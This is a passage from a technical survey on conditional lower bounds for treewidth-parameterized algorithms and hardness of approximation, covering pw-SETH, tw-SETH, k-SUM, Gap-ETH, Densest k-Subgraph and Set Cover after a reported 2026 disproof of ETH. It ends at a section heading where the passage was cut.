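2. All neighbors of b are in this bag, so the algorithm can now forget whether it chose b. For each subset of {a, c} it keeps the better of the two options. The values are 1 for ∅ (by choosing b), 1 for {a}, 1 for {c} and 2 for {a, c}.
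3. Vertex d enters. It is adjacent to a and c, so it can only join ∅, which gives {d} the value 2. The largest value in the final table is 2, for {d} and for {a, c}.

Where two branches of the tree meet, the algorithm adds their values for each subset and subtracts the subset's size, because both values include it.

The algorithm takes 2^t steps, up to a polynomial factor, because each vertex in the bag has two possible states, chosen or not chosen. Coloring a graph with q colors takes q^t steps for the same reason. Dominating Set needs three states, because a vertex outside the solution may already have a chosen neighbor or may still need one. The difficulty is in combining the tables where two branches meet. A vertex has a chosen neighbor if it has one in either branch, so each entry of the combined table depends on many pairs of entries, and trying all pairs takes about 9^t steps. Alber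 and colleagues lowered this to 4^t, and van Rooij and colleagues reached 3^t with fast subset convolution, an algebraic method that combines the two tables without listing the pairs. This running time matched the size of the table, and van Rooij and colleagues thought their algorithm was probably optimal.

### Lower bounds on the base

Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh (2010), in *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal*, confirmed this under SETH. They showed that each of the following algorithms would solve SAT with n variables in time (2−δ)^n times a polynomial, for some δ > 0:

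- a (2−ε)^t algorithm for Independent Set, or for Max Cut, the problem of dividing the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them;
- a (3−ε)^t algorithm for Dominating Set, or for Odd Cycle Transversal, the problem of deleting as few vertices as possible to leave a bipartite graph;
- a (q−ε)^t algorithm for coloring with q colors, for any q ≥ 3.

The SAT formulas in this theorem may have clauses of any width, so each of these algorithms would refute CNF-SETH.

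The proof for Independent Set shows why wide clauses are not a problem. It represents each variable as a long path. The independent set must contain half of the path's vertices, normally every second one. Choosing the odd positions sets the variable to true, and choosing the even ones sets it to false.

Each clause becomes a ladder with one rung per literal. If the number c of literals is odd, one adds a dummy literal that is always false. Each literal has a vertex joined to both ends of its rung, forming a triangle. Two more vertices complete the gadget: "start" is joined to the first vertex of the ladder's upper rail, and "end" to the last. An independent set contains at most one vertex from each triangle, so it has at most c + 2 vertices in the gadget.

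Suppose an independent set has size c + 2 but contains no literal vertex. It must contain start, end and one rail vertex from every rung, and consecutive rungs must use opposite rails. Start forces the first rung to use the lower rail, so the second uses the upper rail. Since c is even, the last rung also uses the upper rail, which conflicts with end. A set of size c + 2 therefore has to include a literal vertex. Each literal vertex is also joined to its variable's path, at an even position if the literal is positive and at an odd position if it is negated. The set can therefore include a literal vertex only if the literal is true.

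A path can, however, switch from odd to even positions once without losing a vertex, which would make a variable true for some clauses and false for others. To handle this, Lokshtanov and colleagues connect n + 1 copies of the construction in a row. The n paths can switch at most n times in total, so at least one copy contains no switch, and the assignment in that copy satisfies the formula.

We decompose the graph by sweeping along all n paths at once, keeping about one vertex of each path in the bag and passing through one clause gadget at a time. The ladder for a wide clause is long, but the bag holds only a few of its vertices at a time. The pathwidth is therefore at most n + 4 for every clause width, so a (2−ε)^t algorithm would decide the formula in time (2−ε)^(n+4) times a polynomial. A clause with 1,000 literals, whose gadget has 3,002 vertices, does not affect this bound. Splitting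 that clause into clauses of width three first would add 997 variables, each with its own path through the whole graph, and could increase the pathwidth by 997.

The number of clauses does not matter either, since extra clauses only make the graph longer. Lokshtanov and colleagues remarked in 2010 that SETH had found little use because it lacked a sparsification lemma, and that bounds for treewidth do not require one. These bounds survived the refutation of SETH because they do not depend on such a lemma.

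For Dominating Set, the reduction must use less width per variable. To exclude a (3−ε)^t algorithm, the graph's width must be only about n/log₂ 3, or 0.631n, so the reduction cannot give each variable its own path. Lokshtanov and colleagues let groups of variables share groups of paths. Each path has three possible states, so 12 paths have 3^12 = 531,441 combinations, just enough for the 2^19 = 524,288 assignments of 19 variables. This uses 0.632 units of width per variable, and larger groups bring that figure as close to 0.631 as the proof requires.

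### Why the October algorithms do not refute CNF-SETH

The October 2026 algorithms solve k-SAT in subexponential time for every fixed k, but they slow down as k grows. Dias and Lima report that OpenAI's clause-based algorithm has the exponent n(log log n)^(k+1)/(log n)^(1/(2k)) on general k-SAT formulas. The power of log n in the denominator falls from 1/6 at k = 3 to 1/20 at k = 10. OpenAI's best bound has the same form for every k, but its hidden constant depends on k.

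Sparsification is one source of this dependence. According to Brunner and colleagues, sparsifying with parameter ε leaves up to n · (k/ε)^(O(k)) clauses in each formula. For fixed k and ε, this is linear in n. If k can be as large as n, the bound is trivial because it exceeds the number of different clauses on n variables.

The counting trick for Dominating Set also works for wide clauses, but it adds about one new variable per clause. Formulas with O(n) clauses of any width can therefore be solved in subexponential time. With n² clauses, the trick creates about n² variables, and the algorithm becomes much slower than trying all 2^n assignments. If CNF-SETH is true, the hard formulas must have many more clauses than variables.

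The October algorithms are not faster than the dynamic program for Independent Set either when running time is measured by treewidth. Their exponent depends on the number of vertices, and in the reduction above each of the n paths has 2m(n+1) vertices, while the width is only n + 4.

The new subexponential algorithms are faster than dynamic programming on extremely large graphs whose treewidth is proportional to the number of vertices N. Gaspers's path decompositions for graphs of maximum degree three have width about 0.1398N, which gives a running time of roughly 2^(0.1398N) for Independent Set. Better decompositions cannot make this subexponential, because random graphs in which every vertex has three neighbors almost always have pathwidth at least 0.1032N − 2.

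### pw-SETH and tw-SETH

Many treewidth lower bounds follow from hypotheses even weaker than CNF-SETH. The primal graph of a formula has a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. In 2015, Yoichi Iwata and Yuichi Yoshida proposed what is now called the Primal Treewidth SETH (tw-SETH). It states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm given a formula and a width-t tree decomposition of its primal graph decides satisfiability in time (2−ε)^t times a polynomial. *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (Lampis, 2024) introduced the corresponding hypothesis for path decompositions, pw-SETH. CNF-SETH implies pw-SETH, and pw-SETH implies tw-SETH because every path decomposition is a tree decomposition.

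Lampis states pw-SETH for 3-SAT, but the October algorithms do not refute it, because their exponent depends on the number of variables, which can be far larger than the pathwidth. Clause length also makes no difference to pw-SETH. The variables of a clause are all adjacent in the primal graph, so some bag contains all of them. To split the clause, we can insert copies of this bag into the decomposition and add the new variables to them one or two at a time. This raises the width by at most two, however many new variables there are. The same splitting does not work for SETH and CNF-SETH, because their bounds depend on the total number of variables.

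Lampis proved that pw-SETH also remains equivalent to the original version if one limits how often a variable may occur or asks for the largest number of satisfied clauses. More importantly, it is equivalent to the lower bounds that it implies for many problems. If an algorithm achieved any one of the following running times on graphs of pathwidth p, for some ε > 0 and up to a polynomial factor, then all of them would be achievable:

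- (q−ε)^p for coloring with q colors, for some q ≥ 3;
- (3−ε)^p for Dominating Set;
- p^((1−ε)p) for Chromatic Number;
- n^((1−ε)p) for List Coloring on n vertices, where each vertex has its own list of allowed colors.

The SETH-based reductions went only one way. A faster algorithm for three colors would have refuted SETH, but nobody knew how to turn one into a faster algorithm for four. Because of the equivalences, every failed attempt to beat the bound for one of these problems is some evidence for the bounds on all the others. This evidence is limited, since the 3SUM and All Pairs Shortest Paths conjectures had similar families of equivalent problems and both turned out to be false.

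The list of problems equivalent to tw-SETH is shorter. Iwata and Yoshida proved that it includes Independent Set with running time (2−ε)^t, but Dominating Set is missing because its best algorithm needs fast subset convolution where branches meet. Researchers can also prove further bounds from the new hypotheses. *Generalized Graph Packing Problems Parameterized by Treewidth* (2025) reduces directly from pw-SETH, which avoids repeating the standard constructions that a proof from SAT would need.

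### Support from k-SUM

pw-SETH has some support that does not come from satisfiability. Lampis derived it from the Set-Cover Conjecture, which has no known relation to SETH. The Hyperclique Hypothesis would have implied it as well, but that hypothesis is false.

*k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (Lampis, 2025) shows that if tw-SETH is false, then for some ε > 0 and all large enough k, a randomized algorithm solves k-SUM in time n^((1−ε)k/2). k-SUM is the problem of choosing one number from each of k lists of n numbers so that they add up to zero. The standard method lists all n^(k/2) sums from the first half of the lists, does the same for the second half and looks for a match. Lampis's k-SUM Hypothesis is that no algorithm runs in time n^(k/2−ε). It is still open, because the algorithms that refuted the 3SUM conjecture beat n² but not n^1.5.

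The proof uses the fact that a formula of pathwidth p can describe a nondeterministic computation with about p bits of memory, where each bag holds the contents of the memory at one moment. A natural computation for k-SUM goes through the lists, guesses a number from each and stores the running total. To match the standard method, the total has to fit into about (k/2) log₂ n bits, or 50 bits for ten lists of 1,000 numbers. A hash function that roughly preserves sums can shorten the numbers, but with only 50 bits, some combinations will appear to add up to zero when they do not. Avoiding such false matches takes about 100 bits.

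Lampis solves this by describing the computation many times in the same formula. All copies use the same 50-bit hash function and have to agree on its value halfway through the lists. Each copy also has its own second, very short hash function. If k-SUM has no solution, a false match passes each of these second tests with probability at most about one half, so it is very unlikely to pass all of them. Each copy has a path decomposition, and linking the copies at their midpoints turns these paths into a tree. This is why the theorem concerns tw-SETH. Whether the k-SUM Hypothesis also implies pw-SETH is open.

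### An exact base for a whole class of problems

Researchers have continued to prove exact bases since the disproof of ETH. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues, November 2026) determined the base for a large family of optimization problems in which each variable takes a value from a fixed finite set D. Each constraint has a finite cost that depends on the values of its variables, and the goal is to minimize the total cost. An instance may also restrict any variable to any subset of D.

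The usual table-based algorithm runs in time |D|^t times a polynomial, but sometimes a smaller base is possible. Greilhuber and colleagues show that the right base is c, the size of the largest set S of values for which some combination of the available constraints costs 1 if two variables have the same value from S and 0 if they have different values from S. Such a combination can express Max Cut if c is 2 and coloring with c colors if c is at least 3. For c at least 2, tw-SETH therefore rules out time (c−ε)^t. The longer part of the proof gives an algorithm that runs in time c^t times a polynomial.

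One of their examples has three values and a single cost function:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

None of the three values is always at least as good as another. For instance, x = 1 has a lower cost than x = 2 if y = 0, but a higher cost if y = 1. However, whatever values the other variables take, the average cost of 0 and 2 is no higher than the cost of 1, so changing a variable from 1 to the better of the other two never makes the solution worse. We can therefore remove 1 from the options of any variable that may take all three values. Every variable then has at most two possible values, and the table algorithm takes 2^t steps instead of 3^t. The costs can express the constraint that two variables with values in {0, 1} differ, using an extra variable fixed at 2, so c is 2 and no smaller base is possible under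 tw-SETH.

Greilhuber and colleagues obtained their main result from conversations with AI tools. They state the lower bound for treewidth under tw-SETH and for pathwidth under pw-SETH, and note that both hypotheses follow from CNF-SETH.

### XNLP and subexponential running times

ETH could not determine the base of the exponential in the treewidth t, but it ruled out running times of 2^(o(t)) for Independent Set and similar problems, and 2^(o(t log t)) for some harder ones. The bound for Independent Set followed from the bound for graphs with N vertices, because t is smaller than N. The bound in N is now false, but this does not give an algorithm that runs in time 2^(o(t)) times a polynomial.

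tw-SETH still rules out such an algorithm, since 2^(o(t)) eventually drops below 1.9^t. But to exclude subexponential running times, one does not have to assume anything about exact bases. Molter shows that FPT ≠ W[1] is enough if the exponent has computable cutoffs.

The argument relies on XNLP, the class of problems with a parameter k that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in time f(k) times a polynomial using only f(k) · log n bits of memory. Clique is in this class because the algorithm can guess k vertices, store their names in about k log₂ n bits and check every pair. Independent Set is also in XNLP if the input includes a path decomposition and the parameter is its width divided by log n. The algorithm goes through the bags in order, guesses whether to choose each new vertex, and stores its choices only for the current bag. Lampis used the same link between pathwidth and memory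 for k-SUM.

Bodlaender and colleagues proved that Independent Set with this parameter is XNLP-hard, which means that every problem in XNLP reduces to it. In particular, finding a k-clique reduces to Independent Set on a graph whose pathwidth is at most g(k) times the logarithm of its number of vertices. By Molter's transfer argument, an algorithm for Independent Set running in 2^(o_eff(t)) times a polynomial would then put Clique in FPT. The same holds for Vertex Cover, Feedback Vertex Set, Odd Cycle Transversal and coloring with a fixed number of colors. For Dominating Set, a different reduction keeps the solution size b below a function of k, which gives a stronger bound that excludes f(b) · 2^(o_eff(t)) for any computable function f.

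### Chromatic Number

For Chromatic Number, the number of colors is part of the input. A graph of treewidth t never needs more than t + 1 colors, so the table algorithm takes about t^t, or 2^(t log t), steps. To recover the old lower bound, which ruled out 2^(o(t log t)) time under ETH, the reduction from Clique must produce graphs in which t log t, not just t, is at most g(k) · log n.

Molter does this by letting the number of colors grow with the input. The reduction goes through an intermediate problem with a series of rounds. Each round involves k choices, each with at most M options, where M is the length of the input, and the choices in consecutive rounds must satisfy certain conditions. Bodlaender and colleagues had shown how to express these choices by coloring a graph with q colors, using each vertex as a digit in base q. A choice among M options then takes about log_q M vertices,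 so more colors mean fewer vertices.

But each extra color also adds a vertex to every bag, because every bag has to contain the clique of q vertices that fixes the names of the colors. Each bag also contains the choices of two consecutive rounds, so the width is on the order of k(1 + log_q M) + q. Molter sets q to about √(log₂ M). For M = 2^256 this gives 16 colors, so one choice takes 64 vertices and the clique adds 16. With three colors, the choice would take 162 vertices.

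In general, t is at most on the order of (k + 1) · log M/log log M. For fixed k, log t is at most about log log M, so t log t is at most a function of k times log M, and hence a function of k times log n. So if FPT ≠ W[1], Chromatic Number has no algorithm running in 2^(o_eff(t log t)) times a polynomial. With the vertex cover number as the parameter, the same assumption is so far known to rule out only 2^(O(p)). For treewidth, SH rules out only 2^(O(t^(1−ε))). Lampis's equivalence gives more than ETH did, because pw-SETH fixes even the constant in the exponent.

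The table compares the bounds on the exact running time with those that follow from FPT ≠ W[1]. All running times may include a polynomial factor in the input length.

| Problem | Known algorithm | Excluded for every ε > 0 | Assumption | Excluded if FPT ≠ W[1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Set | 2^t | (2−ε)^t | tw-SETH | 2^(o_eff(t)) |
| Coloring with a fixed number q ≥ 3 of colors | q^t | (q−ε)^t | tw-SETH | 2^(o_eff(t)) |
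| Dominating Set | 3^t | (3−ε)^t | pw-SETH | 2^(o_eff(t)) |
| Odd Cycle Transversal | 3^t | (3−ε)^t | CNF-SETH | 2^(o_eff(t)) |
| Chromatic Number | t^t | t^((1−ε)t) | pw-SETH | 2^(o_eff(t log t)) |

### Computing the treewidth

All these running times assume that the input comes with a decomposition, but finding one of minimum width is NP-hard. *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (Bonnet, 2024) lists the main options for a graph with n vertices and treewidth k. One can compute the treewidth exactly in 1.7347^n steps, or in 2^(O(k²)) · n^4 steps, which is faster if k is small. An algorithm with running time 2^(O(k)) · n finds a decomposition at most about twice as wide as necessary. If the width doubles, the 2^t algorithm for Independent Set takes about 4^k steps instead of about 2^k.

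ETH originally gave only a weak lower bound for computing treewidth. *An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth* (2022), by Korhonen and Lokshtanov, rules out 2^(o(√n)) time under ETH, using a reduction from another width measure, which squares the number of vertices in the process. Bonnet strengthened this to rule out 2^(o(n)) time with a direct reduction from 3-SAT, in which the graph is only a constant factor larger than the formula.

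Bonnet's graph consists of three cliques, A, B and C, with edges between them. For each variable, B has a group of γ vertices that stands for true and C has a group of γ vertices that stands for false, where γ is a constant. Every vertex in one group is adjacent to every vertex in the other. For each clause, A has seven vertices, one for each satisfying assignment of the clause's three variables. Each of these vertices is adjacent to the three groups that match its assignment.

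In such a graph, some decomposition of minimum width has a bag that contains at least one end of every edge between the cliques. The smallest such bag consists of one group per variable, which amounts to choosing an assignment, and all clause vertices except those whose three groups are in the bag. Each satisfied clause accounts for exactly one of these exceptions. For n variables and m clauses, the bag therefore has γn + 7m vertices minus the number of satisfied clauses, so the treewidth determines the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied.

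The other bags may need up to γ more vertices, which could hide a difference of a single clause. Bonnet therefore starts with γ + 1 separate copies of the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least γ + 1 clauses in total, and the treewidth is at least one higher than it can be for a satisfiable formula.

Under SH, Brunner and colleagues restate the bound as ruling out time 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) for every ε > 0. The disproof of ETH does not obviously yield a subexponential algorithm for treewidth. An elimination order of the vertices describes a tree decomposition, but it takes about n log₂ n bits to write down. The October algorithms gain nothing from an encoding of that size, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* explains for connectivity problems.

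Bonnet also proved that approximating treewidth within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. This theorem does not use ETH, so the October 2026 disproof did not affect it. A third result is that, under ETH, approximating treewidth within some constant factor greater than 1 requires time 2^(n^(1−o(1))). That bound already allowed for a loss of n^(o(1)) in the exponent, so replacing ETH with SH should not weaken it.

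## Hardness of approximation

An approximation algorithm finds a solution that is worse than the best one by at most a guaranteed factor. Bonnet's theorem that approximating treewidth within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard assumes only P ≠ NP, as do many of the best-known hardness results, so the disproof of ETH does not affect them. The disproof affects, however, bounds on how long an approximation takes and results that assumed ETH or the stronger Gap-ETH.

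### What still rests on P ≠ NP

Set Cover is the problem of covering u elements with as few of the given sets as possible. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the set that covers the most uncovered elements, uses at most about ln u times the minimum number. Lin and Zheng (2026), in *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover*, trace the history of the matching lower bound. In 1998 Uriel Feige showed that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of (1−ε) ln u, assuming that some problem in NP has no n^(O(log log n))-time algorithm. Later work by Dana Moshkovitz, Irit Dinur and David Steurer replaced this assumption with P ≠ NP. The October 2026 disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not have undermined even Feige's original version, because the new 3-SAT algorithms are far slower than n^(O(log log n)).

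Only some of the hardness results for the Shortest Vector Problem survive. The problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, which is the set of all sums of integer multiples of some given vectors. Hirahara, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems*, report that approximating the length within any constant factor is NP-hard. They prove that it is also W[1]-hard, with the length as the parameter. Neither result involves ETH. In 2018, however, Divesh Aggarwal and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz used Gap-ETH to show that, for certain ways of measuring length, some constant-factor approximation takes time exponential in the dimension of the lattice. Hirahara and colleagues point out that only the reduction behind this bound survives.

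### Gap reductions and Max-3-SAT

An ordinary reduction from 3-SAT rarely shows that a problem is hard to approximate. If a formula with a million clauses is unsatisfiable, some assignment may still satisfy 999,999 of them. An algorithm for Max-3-SAT that guarantees at least 99% of the maximum number of satisfied clauses cannot distinguish this formula from a satisfiable one.

The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, provides a gap reduction from 3-SAT to itself. The reduction turns satisfiable formulas into satisfiable formulas, and unsatisfiable formulas into ones where every assignment violates at least a fraction ρ of the clauses, for some constant ρ > 0. If ρ were 2%, no assignment could satisfy more than 980,000 of a million clauses in the unsatisfiable case, so an algorithm that always satisfies at least 99% of the maximum possible number of clauses would reveal whether the original formula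 was satisfiable. In general, approximating Max-3-SAT within any factor below 1/(1−ρ) is NP-hard.

A bound on running time also requires the new formula to be small. Dinur's version of the theorem, published in 2007, turns a formula with s variables and clauses into one with m = O(s · log^c s) clauses, for some constant c. A 2^(o(m))-time approximation algorithm would then decide the original formula in time 2^(o(s · log^c s)), which can be more than 2^s and so does not contradict ETH. Because of the extra factor of log^c s, ETH and Dinur's theorem together excluded only approximation algorithms running in time 2^(o(m/log^c m)).

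Under SH, the logarithmic factors in Dinur's reduction no longer matter. Suppose an algorithm could distinguish the two cases in time 2^(m^0.9). Running it on the reduction's output would decide the original formula with an exponent of about s^0.9 · (log s)^(0.9c). That exponent is below s^0.95 for all large s (from about s = 2^125 if c = 1 and constants are ignored), so SH would be false. Brunner et al. and Manurangsi conclude that, for some constant r > 1 and every ε > 0, no algorithm approximates Max-3-SAT within a factor of r in time 2^(m^(1−ε)).

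This bound cannot be improved much, because Anthropic's recursion finds the exact maximum in time 2^(O(m/√log m)). Approximation therefore cannot require truly exponential time either.

### Gap-ETH

To avoid the logarithmic factor in Dinur's theorem, researchers who wanted sharper bounds assumed the gap directly. Dinur proposed this assumption, Gap-ETH, in 2016, as did Manurangsi and Prasad Raghavendra. *Approximation and Inapproximability of Non-Preemptive Dial-a-Ride* (2026) defines Gap-ETH as the assumption that, for some constants ρ and τ > 0, no deterministic O(2^(τq))-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with q clauses from those where every assignment violates at least a fraction ρ of the clauses. The number of variables is proportional to q.

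Gap-ETH is also false. Any algorithm that decides satisfiability also distinguishes satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses. The October algorithms do so in time 2^(O(q/√log q)), which is below 2^(τq) for every τ > 0 once q is large enough.

SH does not need a separate gap version, because the gap follows from SH by Dinur's theorem, though with a slightly weaker exponent. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) shows the effect of this loss on the problem of connecting n points in d-dimensional space by the shortest possible network, which may have extra junctions. The best algorithms for coming within a factor of 1 + ε have an exponent proportional to (1/ε)^(d−1), so in three dimensions halving the error quadruples the exponent. Gap-ETH would have implied that this dependence is optimal up to a constant factor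 in the exponent, but SH gives only a nearly tight bound. It is not known whether another surviving hypothesis would give the tight bound, either here or for the Euclidean Traveling Salesman problem, where earlier bounds also relied on Gap-ETH.

### Clustering

A more specialized hypothesis, about Vertex Cover on graphs where every small set of vertices has many neighbors, failed for a different reason. Vincent Cohen-Addad and colleagues had used it to derive a lower bound for Euclidean k-means, where the task is to choose k centers for n points that minimize the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest center. The bound nearly matched the running time of known algorithms, which come within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum in time 2^(k/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent and a polynomial factor.

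Karthik and Minzer (2026), in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means*, show that an algorithm from 1995 solves the relevant instances in polynomial time, so the assumption is false in the range that the proof needs. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found this refutation. Karthik and Minzer then recover the lower bound under SH, by adapting the earlier construction. Its basic form works like this:

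1. Take a sparse graph with n vertices and m edges, and give each vertex one of k colors at random.
2. Turn each edge into a point with a coordinate for every vertex and every color. The point has a 1 for each of its two ends and each of their colors, and 0 elsewhere.
3. If the graph has a vertex cover of size α, assign each edge to an end in the cover, and put edges assigned to vertices of the same color into one cluster. The total cost is then about 3m − km/α.

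A smaller vertex cover therefore gives a lower-cost clustering. If the smallest cover is larger by a factor of 1 + δ, the cost should rise by about δkm/α, or a fraction δk/(3α) of the total. To detect this increase, the clustering algorithm needs an ε of about that fraction, which makes k/ε proportional to α and hence to n. A clustering algorithm running in time 2^((k/ε)^0.9) would then approximate Vertex Cover in time 2^(O(n^0.9)), which is impossible under SH by Dinur's theorem.

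The difficult part is ruling out clusterings that have a low objective value without giving a small cover, which can happen, for example, when edges share many neighbors. The earlier proof used its special graphs to prevent this, while Karthik and Minzer use properties of the coloring and a version of the construction for hypergraphs. The resulting bound rules out algorithms that run in time 2^((k/ε)^(1−β)) times a polynomial for every β > 0, provided k is larger than 1/ε by more than a power of log k and n is larger than k/ε by more than a power of log n.

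### Densest k-Subgraph

SH matters more for Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of choosing k of a graph's n vertices with as many edges as possible among them. Nobody has proved that approximating it within even a constant factor is NP-hard, so the evidence of its difficulty comes from stronger assumptions. The best polynomial-time algorithm, by Aditya Bhaskara and colleagues, guarantees only a factor of about n^(1/4).

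Manurangsi's 2017 result and its October 2026 replacement use the same reduction but different assumptions. In the table, L stands for log₂ n, and the ratios are easier to compare by their logarithms.

| Assumption | Ratio that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves | Logarithm of the ratio | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-ETH | n^(o(1)) | o(L) | False |
| ETH | n^(1/(log log n)^c) for some constant c > 0 | L/(log L)^c | False |
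| SH | 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0 | L^(1−ε) | Open |

For large n, the SH ratio is the smallest, because a fixed power of L eventually exceeds any power of log L. But with c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the SH ratio is larger than the ETH ratio until L reaches about 2^59.

The reduction goes from 3-SAT to a graph:

1. Apply Dinur's theorem to get a formula with n variables that is either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, and in which each variable occurs in only a constant number of clauses.
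2. Choose a number ℓ. Create a vertex for every way of assigning values to ℓ of the n variables.
3. Join two vertices if they agree on all shared variables and together do not violate any clause.
4. Let k be the number of ways to choose ℓ of the n variables.

For n = 4 and ℓ = 2, the graph has 24 vertices and k is 6. If the formula is satisfiable, restricting a satisfying assignment to each set of ℓ variables gives a clique of k vertices.

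If the formula is far from satisfiable, Manurangsi shows that every set of k vertices has few edges. A dense graph must contain many pairs of groups L and R, each with t vertices, such that every vertex of L is joined to every vertex of R. To bound the number of such pairs, the proof looks at which values the vertices in L and R give to each variable. If some vertex in L makes x true, no vertex in R can make it false. This leaves three possibilities for a variable:

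- **It occurs with at most one value, on one side only.** If there are many such variables, there are fewer values from which to form vertices.
- **One side uses both of its values.** A random selection of ℓ values from that side is then likely to make some variable both true and false, so it is not a valid vertex.
- **Both sides use the same single value.** If this holds for almost all variables, the values form a nearly complete assignment, which must violate many clauses. No vertex in L can contain two variables from a violated clause, because some vertex in R contains the remaining one and the two vertices would not be joined.

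The last two cases rely on the birthday paradox. A selection of ℓ items out of about n contains on the order of ℓ²/n forbidden pairs on average, so few selections avoid all of them. Combining the cases, Manurangsi proves that any k vertices have at most a 2^(−δℓ⁴/n³) fraction of the possible edges between them, for some constant δ > 0. This bound is useful only when ℓ is larger than about n^(3/4).

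The loss under SH comes from the choice of ℓ. The graph has N vertices, where log N is at most about 2ℓ log n. Under ETH, building the graph could take any subexponential time, so ℓ could be n divided by a power of log n. Then both log N and ℓ⁴/n³ equal n up to logarithmic factors, which gives the ratio N^(1/(log log N)^c). Under SH, the construction has to save a fixed power of n in the exponent of its running time, so Manurangsi sets ℓ to n^(1−γ) for a small constant γ. This makes log N about n^(1−γ), but ℓ⁴/n³ falls to n^(1−4γ). The proof takes ε = 5γ to cover the difference and the remaining logarithms.

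The theorem holds even if the graph contains a clique of size k. In that case, an algorithm by Uriel Feige and Michael Seltser achieves a factor of n^δ in time n^(O(1/δ)) for every δ > 0, so no lower bound could rule out approximation within a fixed power of n. Manurangsi also extends the bound to Smallest m-Edge Subgraph, Steiner k-Forest and Quadratic Knapsack, because a good approximation for any of these would give one for Densest k-Subgraph.

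Braverman, Ko and colleagues (2017), in *ETH hardness for densest-k-Subgraph with perfect completeness*, used ETH to show hardness even for approximation within a constant factor close to 1. They proved that it takes roughly N^(log N) time to distinguish an N-vertex graph with a k-clique from one where every set of k vertices lacks a constant fraction of its possible edges. Feige and Seltser's algorithm runs in about that time. The reduction turns a formula with m clauses into a graph where log N is about √m, so N^(log N) is about 2^m. Under SH, the reduction still excludes time N^((log N)^(1−δ)) for every δ > 0, because an algorithm that fast would decide the formula in about 2^(m^(1−δ/2)) time.

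Part of this result would survive even if SH failed. Braverman and colleagues' reduction rules out polynomial-time algorithms as long as 3-SAT cannot be solved in about 2^(√m) steps. Manurangsi's reduction takes more than about 2^(m^(3/4)) steps to run. A 3-SAT algorithm running in time 2^(m^0.7) would therefore remove the support for the large ratio but not for the constant one.

### Set Cover and Dominating Set in FPT time

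In parameterized approximation, the algorithm may take f(k) · n^(O(1)) steps, where k is the size of the best solution. In 2017 Parinya Chalermsook and colleagues used Gap-ETH to show that this extra time often does not help. For Dominating Set, they ruled out every approximation factor g(k), however fast g grows, even in time f(k) · n^(o(k)). The same holds for Set Cover, because Dominating Set is the special case where each set consists of a vertex and its neighbors.

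Researchers have since proved the part about FPT algorithms under FPT ≠ W[1]. Yijia Chen and Bingkai Lin had excluded all constant factors under this assumption before the Gap-ETH result, and Karthik, Bundit Laekhanukit and Manurangsi later excluded factors that grow slowly with the number of sets n. In September 2026, *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover* (Guruswami and Ren) raised the excluded factor to log n/log log n, which is close to the O(log n) factor that the greedy algorithm achieves. The result also excludes every computable factor g(k), because n is either large enough that log n/log log n exceeds g(k) or so small that exhaustive search takes time depending only on k.

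GPT-6 Astra found the proof, which is short. Given a graph G to search for a k-clique, the proof creates one set for each edge of G. It also fixes a number h larger than k(k−1)/2, the number of edges in a k-clique. The proof uses a family of functions that each give every vertex of G one of 2h labels, chosen so that for any 2h vertices, some function gives them all different labels. The elements to be covered are all pairs of a function from this family and a "bad" graph, which is a graph on the 2h labels with at most h edges and no k-clique. The set for an edge of G contains a pair if the function gives the edge's ends the same label, or labels that are not adjacent in the bad graph.

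If G has a k-clique, the clique's edges cover every element. Either two of the clique's vertices get the same label, or some edge of the clique has labels that are not adjacent in the bad graph, because the bad graph has no k-clique. If G has no k-clique, no h edges of G cover every element. Any h edges have at most 2h ends, so some function gives each end a different label. The labeled copy of the h edges is then itself a bad graph, and none of the h edges covers the pair of this function and this graph.

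The number of bad graphs is 2^(O(h log h)), which is polynomial in n if h is about log n/log log n. Solutions therefore have either at most k(k−1)/2 sets or more than log n/log log n. For k = 10, the second bound exceeds the first only if n is above about 2^400, but W[1]-hardness concerns fixed k and growing n.

The disproof did more damage to the lower bounds on running time. Karthik, Laekhanukit and Manurangsi had replaced Gap-ETH with ETH as the assumption behind the bound against f(k) · n^(o(k)) time, but this no longer helps because ETH is false. Guruswami and Ren's own ETH-based bound, which excluded time f(k) · n^(o(k/log k)), lost its support a month after it appeared. Lin and Zheng note that the corresponding bound based on k-SUM, which excludes time f(k) · n^(⌈k/2⌉−ε), still holds for large enough k.

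They also derive a bound from the k-OV Hypothesis. The k-OV problem is to choose one zero-one vector from each of k lists so that every coordinate is 0 in at least one chosen vector. If this takes about n^k steps for vectors of length O(log n), then approximating Set Cover within a factor of roughly log n/(k² log log n) takes more than f(k) · n^(εk) steps, for some constant ε > 0. But the k-OV Hypothesis is also less secure than before, because SETH was the main reason to believe it.

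Guruswami and coauthors (2026) studied how well one can approximate the minimum number of variables that must be true to satisfy a formula without negations, built from four alternating layers of AND and OR. They showed that no FPT algorithm achieves a factor of n^(o(1)) unless FPT = W[2], and this result stands because it does not assume ETH. They also used ETH to rule out factors of n^(O(1/k)) in time n^(o(k)), a bound that the disproof leaves without support.

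### Clique

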